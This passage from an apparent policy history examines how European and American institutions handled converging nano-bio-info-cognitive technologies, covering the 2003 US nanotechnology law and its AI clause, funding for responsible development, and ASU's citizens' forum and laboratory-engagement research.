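All this assumed that the four fields were coming together. Two studies soon checked. The European Parliament's office for assessing science and technology commissioned the one by Berloznik and colleagues, who combined a literature study, the views of four well-known experts and the workshop of June 2006. (They are wrong on one detail, since their literature study claims that no technical scientists took part in the 2004 report. One of the group's AI researchers, Wolfgang Bibel, even spoke at their workshop.)

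The literature study drew on a count of scientific papers that used keywords from two fields at once. Researchers compiled the keywords for each field. For 2003 they found more than 3,000 papers that joined computing with cognitive science, almost 600 that joined it with biotechnology, and about 150 each that joined it with nanotechnology and with new materials. All four totals had grown since 1999, with the nanotechnology total growing fastest.

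These numbers are only suggestive, because they count papers in which two vocabularies appear together. Interest in nanotechnology was rising quickly, so papers that mentioned both it and computing would probably have multiplied without any deeper connection. The study also applied a stricter test from the CTEKS definition, which requires each field to help the other. Computing and cognitive science passed, although computer scientists building practical applications scarcely used the truly innovative findings about the mind. The count covered only pairs of fields, so it could not show whether all four were merging.

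The other study was CONTECS, a project the Commission funded from 2006 to 2008 to plan research on converging technologies in the social sciences and humanities. In *Converging Technologies and their impact on the Social Sciences and Humanities*, Andler, Barthelmé and colleagues (2008) began with more than 100 fields in which someone had claimed or predicted convergence. They grouped these into eight areas, from brain enhancement to robots, and compared the predictions with review articles and interviews with researchers.

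The team found real convergence in some areas, led by neuroscience, biomedicine and synthetic biology, which designs and builds biological parts and systems. It found little evidence of spectacular advances that drew on all four NBIC fields, and thought combinations of two or three were a better subject for study. Predictions were furthest from reality in synthetic biology and in the enhancement of brains and bodies. Cognitive science fitted the scheme worst, because hardly any of it dealt with the nanoscale and most cognitive scientists would not have found the nanoscale relevant to their work.

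The interviews are stronger evidence against a single movement, and they suggest that Europe had answered something smaller than it appeared from Brussels. Many scientists whose work was in the overlap between the fields had never heard of NBIC convergence. Some who had heard of it admitted paying it lip service to get funding, and it was not the reason companies invested. Andler and colleagues concluded that convergence worked mainly as a concept for policymakers and research managers, although they thought the evidence too thin to rule out some influence in laboratories. The American initiative never became national policy, and Andler and colleagues said its promoters seem to have wanted it largely to maintain funding after the nanotechnology programme.

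Daniel Andler had been a member of the 2004 expert group, so the project was not fully independent of it. If anything, this makes the project's result more believable, since it was unflattering to the group's subject. The result also weakens the claim that convergence begins with a shared goal, because scientists were combining fields without one, or at least without one set by policymakers. Andler and colleagues cite the philosopher Joachim Schummer, who argued that technological aims are usually too vague to make disciplines work together. CTEKS had tried to avoid this problem by asking for specific aims, but its proposed project on obesity ranged from genetics to advertising, and it is hard to see what would have made those disciplines work together.

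### What became of the recommendations

The report ended with 16 recommendations. The Commission launched it at a conference in Brussels in September 2004. Coenen, Rader and Fleischer attended and described the event in *Of Visions, Dreams and Nightmares*. They thought the recommendations were a very good start for a debate, but found some ambitious and in need of more work. Commission officials told the audience that much research of the kind CTEKS called for was already under way, a friendly response that also implied little needed to change.

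The group had asked the Commission for a formal policy paper on converging technologies, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of the CONTECS project says that people still came to regard CTEKS as the official EU approach, and that it inspired further research. It also says that some Commission staff were promoting ideas of their own that had little to do with CTEKS.

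Eleven of the recommendations concerned research funding, education, patents and public participation, and most seem to have produced no results under the names the group gave them. The group's first request was for an office to bring together a community of CTEKS researchers through workshops and conferences. The CONTECS interviews suggest that no such community existed four years later. There is no sign of the proposed centres of excellence either. The Commission did make "converging sciences and technologies" a central idea in its nanotechnology funding, but one expert at the 2006 workshop, Hugo De Man, complained that the EU's latest research programme contained far too little on the subject.

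The group also wanted more money for cognitive science, including the study of how people think together. Europe's biggest later commitment in this area, the Human Brain Project, put much of its effort into simulation and computing. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed a protest after the project's leaders moved to drop cognitive neuroscience from its core. The group had also hoped for national debates. Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Instituut said "This is all the participation we have in Europe," referring to the people in the room at the Parliament's workshop.

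The other five recommendations dealt with governance, and their fates were more mixed.

The group wanted a permanent "societal observatory" to monitor research on converging technologies as it happened, study its social effects, and serve as a platform for public debate. Its core members would be social scientists and philosophers who also took part in the research programmes. This would have kept them well informed, but it would also have made them colleagues of the people they were monitoring, and the report gave them no power to stop anything. The Commission never created the observatory. It did fund a project called ObservatoryNANO for four years from 2008, but that covered only nanotechnology and ended with its grant. Some of the observatory's intended work now goes on elsewhere, though there is no evidence that it descends from the 2004 proposal. The European Group on Ethics in Science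 and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, looks out for new issues as part of the EU's Ethics Advice Mechanism. The mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, for instance, covers research towards organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

EuroSpecs was the most original idea and the least finished. It would start from a public need, such as better care for the elderly, and turn it into a design specification. Researchers would then submit competing proposals. The organisers would draw up detailed plans for the best ones and compare each plan with political, regulatory and free-market alternatives, including doing nothing technical. Funding would follow only if scientists, ethicists and citizens' organisations approved. The group also suggested general rules for designers, such as that people should be able to detect the technology around them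 and opt out of it, and that machines should support human judgement instead of replacing it.

Nobody put the EuroSpecs process into practice. It was meant partly to lead to an international code of good conduct, and in 2008 the Commission did recommend a code for nanotechnology research. EuroSpecs probably had little to do with that, because the Commission had already raised the idea of a code in its own nanotechnology strategy, which the group cited. A code for researchers also serves a different purpose from a specification for products.

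Accompanying research, which the group called by the German word *Begleitforschung*, is social research done alongside technical work to identify alternatives before engineers settle on a design. The idea survived, and the EU funded CONTECS, which was itself social research. But in 2008 Andler and colleagues still described the involvement of the social sciences and humanities in converging technologies as weak. They asked the Commission to fund pilot projects that would place researchers from these fields inside technical teams, which is close to what the expert group had requested four years earlier.

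The recommendation on ethics review was more modest. Reviewers check research proposals submitted to the EU for ethical problems, such as the treatment of human subjects and animals. The expert group wanted them to consider the wider ethical and social effects of converging technologies too, once the European Group on Ethics had advised on how to do it. Reviews have since broadened one issue at a time. Applicants to the current programme, Horizon Europe, have to answer questions about misuse and artificial intelligence, for example. There is little sign that the 2004 report caused this change. The ethics group is still active, and the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* presents advice that the group gave in November 2026. But advising the Commission on policy is separate from reviewing individual projects, so the group's survival does not mean that the recommendation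 succeeded.

Finally, the group asked for "a strict line" between military ambitions for converging technologies and their development in Europe, though it accepted security research within limits, including work on detecting biological weapons and cyber attacks. For some years EU practice came fairly close to this, and the Horizon 2020 research programme funded only civil projects. Then in 2021 the EU opened the European Defence Fund, with nearly €8 billion over seven years for military research and development. The European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026) reports on a forthcoming publication arguing that the EU should consider giving priority in its next long-term budget to emerging technologies with both civilian and military uses.

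## The American nanotechnology law of 2003

The NBIC report and the European reply to it were only advisory, but in 2003 the U.S. Congress passed a law on nanotechnology. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which President Bush signed on 3 December, required the President to run a national nanotechnology programme that included early study of nanotechnology's social effects. The National Nanotechnology Initiative had until then depended on the President's support, and the Act also gave it a basis in law.

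The Act authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress provides the money through annual appropriations laws. The Act allotted 87 per cent of the authorised total to NSF and the Department of Energy, and less than 1 per cent to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### Duties towards society

The law lists eleven activities that the programme must carry out. The tenth, in section 7501(b)(10) of title 15 of the federal code, is to consider ethical, legal, environmental and "other appropriate societal concerns" while nanotechnology is still developing. Congress named two concerns in particular: the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence, a central aim of the NBIC report, and its use in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

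The Act sets out four ways of doing this:

- The programme must set up research to identify societal concerns, and spread the results widely.
- The interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres that it funds must include activities that address those concerns.
- "Insofar as possible", the programme must integrate research on those concerns with the technical research.
- The National Nanotechnology Coordination Office, the staff that serves the participating agencies, must provide for regular public discussions, for example through citizens' panels, consensus conferences and educational events.

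These duties differ a good deal in strength. Suppose a university wins a grant for a centre to make solar cells from new nanomaterials. It could meet its duty by paying a philosopher to run an evening seminar on ethics, since the Act does not require the chemists to attend or to change anything. Integration requires more. For example, the chemists might choose between two materials partly on the basis of a toxicologist's results or comments from people living near the planned factory. But the Act requires integration only "insofar as possible", which leaves the funding agencies to decide how much to attempt.

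The duty to hold public discussions has a similar weakness. The Act's list of formats includes consensus conferences and educational events but ends with the words "as appropriate", so an office that held only educational events would probably comply. Those events inform people about nanotechnology without asking them for recommendations. In a consensus conference, a Danish format, lay people study a subject, question experts and write recommendations. Under the Act, the National Science and Technology Council, which plans the programme for the White House, must consider these recommendations.

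The Act also lacked the guaranteed share of the budget that had protected ELSI research. Fisher and Mahajan report in *Contradictory intent?* (2006) that the House Science Committee defeated an amendment to set aside at least 5 per cent of the programme's money for research on societal and ethical implications. Congress did reserve money for other research in the same Act, directing $25 million a year of the Energy Department's authorisation to consortia that would combine nanotechnology with biology and molecular imaging.

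### A centre, a yearly account and outside reviewers

The Act called for an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to collect and carry out studies of nanotechnology's effects on society, anticipate problems and recommend ways to prevent them. No agency had to respond to its recommendations, and the Act set no budget for it. No centre of that name opened, but from 2005 NSF funded two university centres instead, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara.

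Congress also required a yearly report showing what each agency spent on the duties towards society. This was sensible, since it lets outsiders compare promises with spending. The latest edition is the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). The Act makes the report due at the same time as the President's budget request, but this one is dated April 2026, eleven months after the request went to Congress. Its tables give one figure per agency for "responsible development", which combines toxicology with social research, so a member of Congress could not use them to find out how much the government spends on questions of ethics or fairness.

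The National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, had to review the programme every three years. The Act lists thirteen matters for the reviewers to cover, one of which is whether the programme has adequately considered societal concerns. Several others deal with commercial success and America's position relative to other countries. The Act also required an advisory panel to assess societal concerns. In 2004 President Bush gave this role to his existing council of science advisers, who also advised on many other subjects.

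Congress later relaxed the timetable. The United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2011) still required an outside review every three years, a report from the advisory panel every two, and a new strategic plan every three. By 2022 the law required the review and the report every four years and the plan every five. Longer intervals save work in a maturing field, but they make reviewers less likely to catch a problem early.

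The amended text also appears to contain a drafting error. It requires the director of the Coordination Office to report to the President every four years on "assessments under subsection (c)". In that part of the Act, subsection (c) requires a study of responsible development that must cover AI. The drafters probably copied the wording from the closely matching section on the advisory panel, where subsection (c) lists the panel's duties. There is no sign that any official has read the requirement as a standing order to report on AI.

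### The study that had to consider AI

Congress ordered the study only once, as part of the first outside review. The study was to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible development. The Act listed six subjects: self-replicating nanoscale machines, the release of such machines into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The review was due in June 2005, and the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* appeared in 2006.

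In its preface, the committee grouped AI with other topics from science fiction among the "more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology" and decided that assessing them would be "premature and speculative at best". It chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

Chapter 4, on responsible development, is accordingly mostly about toxicity. It describes two experiments in which researchers put carbon nanotubes, minute cylinders of carbon atoms, into the lungs of mice and rats. The nanotubes had toxic effects that differed from those of carbon black, a common sooty powder. The committee thought there was too little evidence to assess the risk to people rigorously, and recommended more research and some precautions in the meantime. It said that ethical considerations specific to nanotechnology "have not come into focus", though it wanted the public to take part in decisions.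 The chapter does not discuss AI. Its conclusions mention only that nanotechnology was converging with the other three NBIC fields, and that each field raised its own ethical issues.

Appendix D summarises the talks at a workshop that the committee held in March 2005. One session covered defensive technologies and human enhancement, both of which were on Congress's list, but none of the speakers discussed AI. George Khushf, a philosopher at the University of South Carolina, came closest when he described the NBIC plans for fast connections between brains and machines. He argued that ethical reflection should be part of such research because scientists already had money to pursue it. The appendix mentions machines that surpass people only in its reading list, which includes Bill Joy's essay and a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil subtitled *When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence*.

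The committee had a reasonable excuse, since it had a very long list of tasks and limited itself to topics on which at least some reliable data existed. Its members were mostly scientists, engineers and business people, who could have said little about when AI might overtake human beings. But Congress had asked whether anyone needed standards or strategies, not when AI would overtake people. That is a question about preparation, which Guston calls anticipation and distinguishes from prediction. Collingridge argued that reliable data usually arrive late, so a rule that excludes subjects without such data also excludes much of what early governance is for.

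The most plausible link between nanotechnology and AI, computer chips, appeared in the committee's own appendix. Stephen Harper of the chip maker Intel told the workshop that the company had been selling chips with transistors less than 100 nanometres wide for five years, and that one of its chips held 1.7 billion devices. In 2012 researchers in Toronto trained an image-recognition network on two graphics chips made with 40-nanometre technology, and its success helped to start the current boom in AI. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced chips, partly to slow China's progress in AI. A short chapter on what cheap computing power might do for AI would probably have been more useful than one on self-replicating machines. This is partly hindsight, since few people in 2006 expected chips to matter so much to AI policy.

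### Speed and reflection

Fisher and Mahajan argued that Congress had put two conflicting research policies into one law. Three of the Act's eleven activities are meant to secure American leadership, increase competitiveness and speed up the deployment of products. They rest on the linear model of research, in which science leads to products, products lead to benefits, and markets and regulators correct any harm afterwards. The passage on society implies that social concerns should influence a technology while people are still designing it. A programme that hurries products to market leaves little time for this, and the Act does not set a priority between the two aims.

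Both policies had support. NSF had forecast that nanotechnology would have an economic impact of more than $1 trillion by 2015, and at least 30 other countries had started programmes or activities. A representative of the industry's trade group told Congress that foreign competitors were ahead in several areas. Officials also remembered the public resistance to nuclear power and GM crops. Philip Bond, an undersecretary of commerce, saw no conflict between the two policies. Six days after the signing, he said the government had to identify legitimate ethical and societal issues early "as a business proposition".

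Bond was mostly right about toxicity. The Rice University chemist Vicki Colvin told the 2005 workshop that C60, a hollow ball of 60 carbon atoms, was very toxic to cells in laboratory tests, but that chemists could make it almost harmless by changing its surface. Colvin wanted chemists and toxicologists to work together from the start, so that toxicology would no longer be "the gate at the end of the process". A company that finds such a problem early can fix the material instead of withdrawing a product. Intel had a similar interest. Harper said the industry needed more research on the risks of carbon nanotubes before it used them in chips, because a health problem could disrupt a factory worth billions. The initiative did change some research in response to such concerns. The National Research Council credits the initiative's coordination for EPA's decision in 2005 to refocus its nanotechnology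 work on toxicity.

The two aims conflict when people reflect on a project and conclude that it should wait or stop. Rosalyn Berne, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, told the workshop that 26 to 32 per cent of the initiative's funds went to military purposes, and asked which weapons the country ought to develop at all. The Act gave nobody the power to act on the answer. Its panels and centres could publish and make recommendations, but officials had only to consider what they said. The Act's text does contain the contradiction that Fisher and Mahajan found, but it caused little trouble in practice, because technology development had nearly all the money and the societal research could not slow it down. Fisher and Mahajan recognised this possibility, writing that the research could become "a sideshow" or the beginning of a new kind of technology development, depending on how agencies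 carried out the Act.

They also offered two readings of the AI clause. Congress was either taking a precaution against a very uncertain but very serious danger or, more cynically, making an empty concession to calm popular fears. The later record fits the cynical reading better, because the one body directly ordered to study the subject set it aside, and the Act attached no consequence to that. But this is weak evidence of what members of Congress intended in 2003. On the day the Act became law, John Marburger, the President's science adviser, described its societal provisions as "heavy machinery" and took them as a sign of extraordinary interest in Congress.

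Congress named AI as a concern in the 2003 law, but the initiative now presents it as a reason to support nanotechnology. In the introduction to the 2026 supplement, the National Science and Technology Council lists AI among the administration's priorities and explains that AI needs new nanomaterials and more efficient chips.

### What the money shows

The yearly reports are the best evidence of how much the duties towards society have mattered. The recent figures are below, in millions of dollars. NIH is the National Institutes of Health, and NIOSH is the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.

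| | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole initiative | 2,248.3 | 2,122.4 | 1,449.1 |
| Responsible development | 53.9 | 49.1 | 15.5 |
| Share of the whole | 2.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| NIH, responsible development | 19.1 | 19.1 | 8.2 |
| NSF, responsible development | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 |
| NIOSH, responsible development | 10.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| EPA, responsible development | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

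The defeated amendment would have reserved five per cent of the 2024 total, or $112 million, for societal and ethical research. That is more than twice what the agencies spent on responsible development.

A comparison with the early years needs more care because the categories have changed. Clayton Teague, who directed the Coordination Office, told the 2005 workshop that agencies had allocated $38.5 million to research on health, safety and the environment, and $42.6 million to ethical and legal issues and public communication. Together these made up about 8 per cent of federal nanotechnology funds. Even then, estimates of the share spent on safety research differed. Barbara Karn of EPA told the same workshop that it was 2 to 3 per cent of the budget, while the committee's final text gave the figure as 3.7 per cent.

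That 8 per cent is not directly comparable with the 2.4 per cent of 2024, because the earlier budget category for society also covered school materials, technical training and public outreach. The $42.6 million therefore probably includes a good deal of education. The initiative now reports education and workforce training separately, and spent $26.6 million on them in 2024. Adding this to responsible development gives $80.5 million, or 3.6 per cent of the total. The earlier plan's figure was almost the same, at $81.1 million, but prices rose by more than half in between and the initiative's budget roughly doubled. On the fairest comparison available, the share fell by about half. The decline was not steady, since safety research alone had grown to roughly $100 million a year by the early 2010s.

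Spending on social research is harder to isolate. NIOSH and EPA deal with physical harm, and most of what NIH and the Food and Drug Administration spend under this heading is probably toxicology too. NSF is the most likely to fund social scientists and philosophers, although it also pays for studies of how nanomaterials behave in the environment. If all of NSF's $13.5 million had gone to social research in 2024, that would have been 0.6 per cent of the initiative's total, and the true figure is probably lower. The same calculation for the 2026 request gives 0.2 per cent.

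That request would have cut the whole initiative by 32 per cent from the year before and responsible development by 68 per cent. The main reason seems to be that responsible development depends on agencies the administration wanted to shrink. NSF's nanotechnology budget would have fallen by two thirds and NIOSH's would have disappeared, although the 2006 study had praised NIOSH for its "national and world leadership" on nanotechnology in the workplace. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, would have received more for nanotechnology than in 2025, but its spending on responsible development would have fallen to zero. A reserved share like the ELSI programme's would have kept responsible development from shrinking faster than the total budget, though it would not have prevented cuts to that total.

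Congress rejected the deepest of the proposed cuts. In its spending laws of early 2026, it gave NSF about $8.75 billion, compared with the President's request of about $3.9 billion, and slightly increased NIH's budget. These laws set no amount for the responsible development of nanotechnology. Each agency sets its own nanotechnology spending within its budget, in consultation with the White House and Congress, so the request is a poor guide to what agencies will spend that year. The supplement came out after Congress had acted, but its 2026 column shows only what the President proposed.

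### Proposals to end or rewrite the Act

The Act's authorisations ran out in 2008. The House passed bills to renew them in 2008 and 2009, but the Senate did not. Congress has still funded nanotechnology every year since, because it can appropriate money without a current authorisation. The National Science and Technology Council puts total funding since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request.

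In 2023 the President's science advisers, acting as the Act's advisory panel, proposed that Congress repeal or rewrite the Act. They considered nanotechnology an established field that no longer needed so much special coordination. That is a fair description of the science, which agencies now fund through programmes on chips, medicine and energy. But the Act also requires research on nanotechnology's effects on society. Repeal would end that requirement unless Congress moved it into another law, even though biologists and chip designers would still get grants from other programmes for their work on nanotechnology.

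In 2025 the National Academies, which include the National Research Council, proposed instead that Congress renew the initiative as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and direct it towards laboratories, instruments and the staff who run them. Their other main recommendations included a public map of facilities, a study of the cost of keeping them up to date, and travel money for researchers from smaller universities. None of the six key recommendations deals with ethics or public involvement, although the Act still requires these reviews to evaluate how well the programme has considered societal concerns.

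In April 2026 the initiative was still considering the academies' recommendations, and the White House was still issuing the yearly report that the Act requires. Congress has amended the timetable, but the AI clause still has its 2003 wording in the text as amended to December 2022.

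## The Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University

In 2004 NSF asked universities to propose a centre for the social research that the 2003 Act required. It expected to fund one centre with about $13 million, but split the money between two. According to Guston, Arizona State University (ASU) received $6.2 million for 2005 to 2010, and the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) received $5 million. Together the two centres cost a little over $2 million a year, while the National Nanotechnology Initiative was spending more than $1 billion.

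ASU had planned four research themes. With less than half the money it had asked for, it dropped two: environmental health and safety, and equity and political economy. It kept privacy and security, and human identity and enhancement. Within five years, the centre brought back equity in place of privacy. NSF renewed the grant in 2010, and the centre then added a theme on nanotechnology in cities.

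According to its award summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the centre set out to test the hypothesis that if research institutions learned more about the social side of their own work, people could steer nanotechnology towards desirable goals and away from undesirable ones. This is hard to test. The centre could show that scientists came to its workshops and thought differently afterwards, but it could not compare how nanotechnology developed in the United States with how it would have developed without the centre.

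### Real-time technology assessment

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely consequences, done to help people make decisions. The US Congress had an office for it from 1972 to 1995, where experts wrote reports for legislators. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) traces how the practice moved closer to the laboratory. In the 1980s the Dutch developed a "constructive" version, which fed assessment into the design of a technology. In the early 2000s Guston and Daniel Sarewitz, a colleague at ASU, proposed "real-time" assessment, in which assessors work alongside researchers from the start and report back as they go, so that the researchers can make small, frequent corrections. This is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because it does not depend on a single early forecast being right.

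The centre divided this work into four strands. In the first, a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology mapped nanotechnology research using databases of papers and patents. The team needed a definition of nanotechnology precise enough for a computer search, and CNS-ASU's *Annual Report for the Period September 15, 2011 to September 14, 2012* records that researchers in other countries adopted it. A map like this shows what scientists are working on now, so a discussion of ethics can start from current research rather than science fiction.

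A second group tracked opinion. CNS-ASU reported that by the centre's fourth year the group had run two national polls of the public and one of leading nanoscientists. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele, Elizabeth Corley and colleagues compared the two populations and found that the scientists worried more about pollution and new health problems, while the public worried more about privacy and jobs. This result did not fit well with a common assumption among officials who feared another GM backlash, that people worried about safety because they knew too little.

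In the third strand, people deliberated on scenarios. Staff drew on the scientific literature to write short scenes about future products, and nanoscientists checked them for technical errors. The centre also ran three longer workshops. One was with the laboratory developing the table-top diagnostic device. Guston reports that it changed the focus of the group's research but doesn't say what the new focus was. Another was with a team that wanted to turn sunlight into liquid fuel, and in the third the centre imagined futures for anticipatory governance. Two of the centre's researchers also taught a graduate course with the City of Phoenix's planning department, in which students wrote scenarios for the city's long-term plan and discussed them with residents.

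In the last strand, social scientists and ethicists went into laboratories and studied whether the scientists' views and choices changed. In one early project, a team met a laboratory group five times over a semester to discuss whatever ethical concerns the scientists had. The scientists mostly wanted to talk about their experimental animals, many of them primates. An outsider with a prepared list of issues in nanotechnology would probably have missed this concern.

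### The citizens' forum of 2008

The centre's largest public engagement exercise was the National Citizens' Technology Forum of March 2008, on the use of NBIC technologies for human enhancement. It adapted the Danish consensus conference to a much bigger country by holding six at once and linking them online. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens’ Technology Forum*, put the number of panellists at 74, who met at universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California.

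More than 350 people applied, according to *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), by the political scientist who ran the surveys. The organisers chose 89, of whom 85 came to the first meeting, and at most 73 answered both the before and after questionnaires. The panels resembled the country in sex, race and age, but not in politics or education. Among panellists, 9 per cent were Republicans and 31 per cent had been to graduate school, compared with 27 per cent and 9 per cent of Americans. The organisers tried to recruit more Republicans but failed.

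Panellists began by answering a questionnaire and reading a 61-page briefing, which David Rejeski and a project manager from the Danish Board of Technology had reviewed for accuracy and balance. The briefing included some of the centre's scenes. In one, people with a chip in their heads wake up knowing whatever a data feed supplied overnight. Each group then met for a weekend with a facilitator. Over the following weeks all six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, and in some they questioned specialists in brain implants, medical regulation, nanotechnology and ethics. On a second weekend each group wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers paid panellists $500 for finishing.

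Cobb asked about five imaginary applications before and after. The figures are percentages of panellists, and the rest had no view or were neutral.

| Application | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that detect disease early | 89 | 89 | 1 | 3 |
| Bionic eyes that magnify and zoom | 32 | 29 | 14 | 36 |
| Information sent to the brain during sleep | 37 | 26 | 27 | 40 |
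| Implants that link one brain to another | 31 | 11 | 30 | 51 |
| Drugs to stop prisoners escaping | 34 | 26 | 41 | 51 |

Only the medical application kept its support. Opinion moved against the other four, although the change on prisoners was small enough to be chance. The share of panellists who thought the benefits of enhancement as a whole would exceed its risks nevertheless doubled from 23 to 46 per cent, while the share who thought the opposite rose from 6 to 28 per cent. These shares could both grow because the proportion with no opinion fell from 55 to 3 per cent.

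Hamlett and colleagues report that support for making insurers pay for enhancements fell from 74 to 55 per cent, but Cobb's table shows a fall from only 40 to 38 per cent. The two can be reconciled if the larger figures leave out everyone who was unsure. The main change was a rise from 14 to 32 per cent in the share who wanted individuals to pay. At the same time, nearly two thirds of the panellists thought the government should guarantee access. After a month to think about it, they still held views that are hard to combine.

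Critics of deliberation say that people in small groups give way to the majority. Cobb tested this by checking whether each group moved further in the direction it already leaned and whether its members' opinions converged. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group moved further in its original direction, and the shift was not statistically significant. This is encouraging, but the groups were tiny, and Cobb points out that few panellists had strong feelings about nanotechnology beforehand. A forum on a more divisive subject, such as stem cells, might go differently.

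The panellists' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, and they became much more confident in their correct answers. But what they knew did not predict how their opinions changed. The study had no comparison group that read the briefing without joining the discussion, so Cobb could not say whether the discussion was necessary or whether a cheaper method would have worked as well.

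The six groups were not asked to agree, but their reports had a lot in common. All six groups doubted that existing regulation would be effective. Some wanted a new agency, and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also asked for more public information and more panels like their own. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing the healthy, and five wanted fair access to the results. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions, and three wanted to protect people's right to refuse an enhancement.

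There is no sign that any decision-maker used these recommendations. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* says the forum had no formal connection to policy, even though recruiters had told applicants that its purpose was to advise policymakers. Guston arranged a briefing for the congressional nanotechnology caucus on 9 March 2009, where researchers handed out summaries. The Colorado panellists wrote an open letter asking their representatives in Congress to listen. The 2003 Act's duty to consider such recommendations covered panels that the federal Coordination Office provided for. A university had run this one under a research grant, so it is unclear whether any official had to respond to it.

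The panellists ended the month more confident that they could understand politics but slightly less confident that officials cared what they thought. The drop was only about two tenths of a point on a scale from 2 to 10, but an exercise in democratic engagement should raise that confidence. Cobb blamed the lack of a link to policy and advised future organisers to arrange one before starting.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

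Erik Fisher, who had co-written the 2006 critique of the Act, wanted to influence research from inside the laboratory. He had spent 33 months with an engineering laboratory in Colorado, where one researcher changed several decisions because of their conversations. At ASU he turned the approach into Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project with its own NSF grant.

The theory behind it is midstream modulation, which means changing research decisions while the work is under way. A government decides what to fund upstream, and regulators and customers deal with the products downstream. In between, scientists make hundreds of small choices about materials, methods and what to try next, and few people outside the laboratory see them.

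The social scientist and a researcher discuss a decision under four headings: opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcomes. For example, a doctoral student might need a solvent to coat nanoparticles. The opportunity is the choice of solvent. The considerations are the factors that bear on that choice, which at first might be the price and what the laboratory has always used. When the social scientist asks what else could matter, the student thinks of the fumes and the toxic waste. The alternatives might be a different solvent or a smaller batch. The outcomes are what each alternative would mean for the experiment and for the people who breathe the air or take away the waste. The student, not the social scientist, then makes the decision.

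Price and habit shaped the student's choice before anyone asked about it, a stage that Fisher's framework calls "de facto". The "reflexive" stage begins when the student notices these influences, and the "deliberate" stage begins when the student takes them into account. The method assumes that many researchers would choose somewhat differently if they noticed more of what influences them.

The plan was for ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each. The project grew to 30 laboratories in 13 countries, working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other fields. Each visit was ideally to last 12 weeks. Fisher reports that researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the studies, discussed values more in 83 per cent, and adjusted their procedures or the direction of their work in 66 per cent, or about 20 laboratories.

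The social scientists were free to drop the four-part protocol, so its use varied between studies. In all 11 studies that used it often, the researchers changed something in their practice. Of the 11 that used it occasionally, about nine recorded a change. The remaining eight did not use it to structure their conversations, and none recorded a change.

This evidence for the protocol is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned the protocol at random. A friendly host would have made it easier for the visitor to keep asking structured questions, and would also have been more willing to change things. Where researchers were busy or suspicious, the visitor might have given up on the protocol and also found no changes. The visitors also recorded the results of their own visits and had reason to hope for good ones. A better test would assign the protocol at random and have someone else count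 the changes.

What changed also matters. In one laboratory the researchers shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, and in another they found a new way to approach an experiment that had failed. Fisher's final report does not describe the conversations that led to either decision, but presents both as evidence that the collaborations made research more efficient and creative as well as more responsive to society. That may be true, and it must have helped persuade laboratories to take part. But any scientist would be glad to save 15 hours, even without considering society. A harder test of responsiveness would be a change that put the laboratory at a disadvantage, such as a slower method that was safer for the neighbours. Fisher left every decision to the researchers, so STIR was never likely to produce many changes of that kind. He recommended that future programmes also avoid telling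 researchers what to do.

Even so, the results deserve some weight. The hosts often said the work sped up their science, contrary to the common objection that it slows science down. One suggested making it part of every PhD project. STIR also had an advantage over the forum because participants could act on a conversation the same afternoon.

### The dispute over speculative ethics

Alfred Nordmann, who had written the European expert group's report, thought that much of the ethical debate about nanotechnology was a waste of effort. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) described a two-step mistake in reasoning. A writer first says that if scientists could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's thoughts. The writer then says what society must do now to protect mental privacy, dropping the "if" and treating something that may never happen as a present problem.

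Nordmann's most extreme example concerned ageing. If medicine could make people immortal, withholding it might amount to murder. He said this reasoning makes it easy to accuse anyone who doubts the research of complicity in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann objected to this habit because ethical attention is scarce, and people who devote it to immortality have less for the technologies already changing their lives. He also argued that speculative ethics lends credibility to whoever is promising the technology, even when the ethicist is horrified by it. And he doubted that people today could judge a transformed future, since its inhabitants would have different values. He contrasted this habit with the response to global warming, where scientists and politicians first checked that the trend was real and then asked what to do about it. He wanted people to ask why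 they should accept a particular promise about a new technology now, and on what evidence.

Nordmann quoted the minutes of a workshop on brain implants. According to the minutes, patients could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and might communicate at close to the speed of speech by 2020 if that trend continued. Nordmann thought this was an abuse of trend lines. The speech implants of 2023 reached about half that speed, so the forecast was too optimistic but not absurd. He was right, though, that no existing trend led to machines that read thoughts, since the new implants decode attempted speech.

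The other example was AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that it was important to consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years because nobody could rule it out. Nordmann objected that a lack of proof against something does not make it likely. This is logically correct, but Bostrom needed the machines only to be possible enough to be worth some thought in advance. Less than half of the 50 years has passed, and governments are already writing laws for AI.

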